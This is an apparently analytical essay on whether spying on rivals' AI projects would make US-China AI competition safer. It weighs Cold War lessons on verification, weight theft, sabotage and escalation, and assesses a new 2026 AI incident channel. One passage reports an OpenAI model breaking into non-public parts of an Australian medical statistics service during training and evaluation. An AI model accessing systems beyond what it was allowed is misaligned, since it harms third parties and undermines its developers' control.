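Whether spying would make rivalry over AI safer depends heavily on how long the dangerous stage of an AI project lasts. In 1961, about three months passed between the launch of the first decisive Corona mission and the corrected estimate of Soviet missiles. The delay did not matter much because the missile sites in the photographs were still unfinished. The same delay would be tolerable if the dangerous stage of an AI project took two years, but if it took a month, rivals would learn of it after it was over.

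There may also be no obvious moment to act. Delaney points out that a country could add computing power so gradually that no single step would seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. They note that American generals have said a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

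Their main reply is only partly convincing. Bad intelligence is dangerous in any race, but the harm it does depends on what a government plans to do with it. The inflated missile estimates of 1960 led to demands for more American missiles. If American policy had been to bomb Soviet missile sites before they were finished, the same estimates might have started a war. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that frightened governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine for it. They are probably right, but a doctrine gives officials a prepared plan and an argument for using it early.

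### Can the thing be counted?

The United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers in 1972 because each could count the other's from space. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, since large-scale training needs so many of them at one or a few sites.

The nuclear record is somewhat encouraging on this point. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how states have checked nuclear agreements. The strongest systems have had no known major failures. Weaker ones have failed, notably an early system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons that focused on sites governments had declared. Inspectors repeatedly missed secret sites, and Iraq nearly developed a nuclear weapon despite their visits.

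Baker thinks states could verify rules on large-scale AI training if they first developed ways to inspect chips without exposing a company's secrets. Inspectors would presumably still need national intelligence agencies to help them find undeclared data centres, just as nuclear inspectors rely on tips from those agencies to find undeclared sites.

But limiting chips would have much the same drawback as limiting launchers. After the 1972 limit on launchers, both sides put more warheads on each missile, and a limit on chips would give both countries a strong reason to get more out of each chip. Better algorithms would be even harder to detect than extra warheads, which could at least be observed in flight tests.

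Counting chips would also not show whether a particular model was dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty used neutron readings to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Researchers are studying what goes on inside models, but their methods do not yet give results that experts generally accept, let alone results that a suspicious foreign government would accept.

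### Can the observer copy what it sees?

A state that copied the weights of a finished AI model would have the model itself and would need only enough chips to run it. By contrast, the United States got only pictures when it photographed the Soviet missile launchers at Yur'ya, and after Soviet agents stole the American plutonium bomb design, Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium.

Delaney argues that a country that is behind has less reason to attack if it can keep stealing the leader's models, because the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate it. This works less well for a country short of chips. Even with identical models, China might not be able to run as many copies as the United States.

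A stolen model also goes out of date as soon as its owner trains a better one. To keep up, the thief would have to keep breaking in, and every attempt would risk discovery. Developers who discovered a theft would tighten their security, which would also hide things that a rival might have found reassuring. This would create a version of the security dilemma, in which the rival could reasonably wonder whether the developers were protecting a product or concealing a race for superintelligence.

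AI Frontiers says there is a fine line between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing its secrets. In 2025, both sides of the argument agreed that security at American AI companies was lax.

Delaney argues that anyone who favours mutual deterrence should want developers not to aim for the highest level of computer security, so that other nations can see into their projects. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect model weights from terrorists, who might use a powerful model to make biological weapons. A company could in principle keep out criminals without being able to stop a major intelligence service, but it could not choose which intelligence service got in or control what happened to the weights afterwards.

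### Would the news be of a weak rival or a close one?

Accurate intelligence reassured Washington in 1961 because it showed that the Soviet Union was far behind. China may not be far behind in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a judgement by Delaney and Peter Wildeford that the United States and China are probably only months apart. In the race models of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a race between two rivals who know each other's strength is most dangerous when the gap is small, at least if a slight lead is enough to win.

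"Months" could mean two or ten, though. An American official who feared that China was two months behind might relax on learning that it was ten, but one who had counted on a ten-month lead would be alarmed to learn that it was two.

Clear evidence of a large gap could also be dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work. Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba was a less extreme gamble than preventive war, but he made it after the Americans had announced how far behind the Soviet Union was.

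A threat of sabotage would also change governments' reasons to lie. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to make the West take him more seriously. A government that expected attacks on its most advanced AI project would want the project to look backward, and AI Frontiers expects it to spread false information to create that impression. Its rivals would know this, so even true reports of weakness would reassure them less.

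### Could the intrusion look like sabotage?

Khrushchev worried that a U-2 might carry an atomic bomb. Satellites alarmed Moscow less, partly because they could only observe. A spy inside an AI developer's computers is more like the U-2, and may be worse, because the same access could let the spy read files, copy a model or damage it. A company that discovers the intrusion may not know which of these the intruder intended.

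Hendrycks and colleagues hope to reduce the danger with an agreed ladder of escalation. Espionage is on the bottom rung, theft of weights and covert sabotage are on the next, and open attacks on data centres are higher up. If every government accepted this order, discovering a spy would not call for a violent response. But an intrusion's place on the ladder depends on what the intruder did, and the victim may have to respond before finding that out.

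A company may also suspect sabotage when there was none. Training results are hard to predict even when the equipment works properly, so a company whose new model turned out badly could blame a foreign government for its own mistake.

States already put up with a lot of hostile activity in their computer networks. Delaney regards cyberattacks as a normal part of international rivalry, unlike missile strikes on another country's data centres. In ordinary times, a government that found a foreign spy in an AI company would probably protest and improve its security. The risk would be greater if the government already expected an attack, as the KGB did when it studied NATO's procedures in 1983.

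AI models can now break into computer systems without an order from any government. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) says that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian medical statistics service during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, and the incident did little obvious damage. If the model had entered a Chinese military network, Beijing might well have mistaken the intrusion for an American operation.

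Governments might have very little time to correct the mistake. Baptista and Chen write in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible.

### Private companies and fast change

Governments built the nuclear arsenals, but private companies are leading the development of AI. Eisenhower could not count Soviet missiles, but he knew how many the United States had. An American president may not know what American AI companies can do, and a Chinese agent inside one of them could hear of an accident before the White House did. Al-Sayed (2026) notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the government only encourages companies to submit their models, and that some recent hacking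 incidents came to light only because companies reported them.

China could discover a dangerous project at an American company and warn Washington about it before officials there understood what the company was doing. This would be an odd situation for deterrence, because a threat is supposed to influence whoever controls the project.

Companies also compete with one another. If an American developer mainly fears a domestic rival, learning that China is far behind will not make it much more careful. Rivalry between Soviet design bureaus had a similar effect in the 1970s.

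Intelligence about China could still matter by influencing government policy. According to Al-Sayed, the Trump administration has cited the need to outpace China as a reason for regulating AI only lightly. Good evidence of a comfortable American lead would weaken that argument. But such evidence does not necessarily change policy, as Kennedy's advisers found when they tried to cut the missile programme in 1961.

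The speed of AI development also makes old intelligence less useful. Building a data centre gives some warning, as building Soviet missile sites did. But once the data centre is running, its owner can train a much better model there without further construction. Fujimoto and Benz add that the technology may have changed by the time diplomats finish negotiating about it.

### A channel for alarming reports

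In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House now calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China still calls it AI.

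US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step meant to reduce misunderstandings. It includes no way to verify or enforce compliance and does not limit what either country can develop.

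The US and China have left much of their superintelligence dialogue and incident channel vague. The White House announcement does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes.

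If one government's intelligence service reported something alarming about the other, the channel could let officials ask for an explanation before they acted. But a government that suspects an attack has little reason to trust a denial, so the timing of a message may matter more than its content.

Suppose that a government finds an intruder in a sensitive network and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. It asks the other side, which says it was an accident. Almost any innocent government would say that, but so would most guilty ones. If 90% of innocent governments and 80% of guilty ones would deny an attack, the chance that it was one falls only from 50% to

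0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 47%.

Now suppose that the other side had reported the accident before the victim noticed anything. A guilty government would rarely do that. If half of innocent governments would send such a warning and only one in 20 guilty ones would, the chance of an attack falls to

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

These figures are invented too, but they suggest that the channel will do the most good if each government reports its own accidents quickly.

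Governments can do that only if they hear about the accidents. The usual model for a channel to share this news is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, which exchange messages around the clock. Al-Sayed notes that those messages concern each government's own actions under arms control agreements. An AI channel would have to carry news about private companies, and she argues that it would be pointless unless governments also regulated those companies and held them accountable.

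Asking about a rival's secret work would be more awkward than reporting an accident. Washington could ask Beijing about a new data centre without exposing a secret source, because the building is visible by satellite. Asking about an unreleased model might mean revealing that it had a spy in the company. Eisenhower faced the same choice between using intelligence and protecting its source, and he kept the U-2 photographs secret while Congress argued about a Soviet lead in bombers that did not exist.
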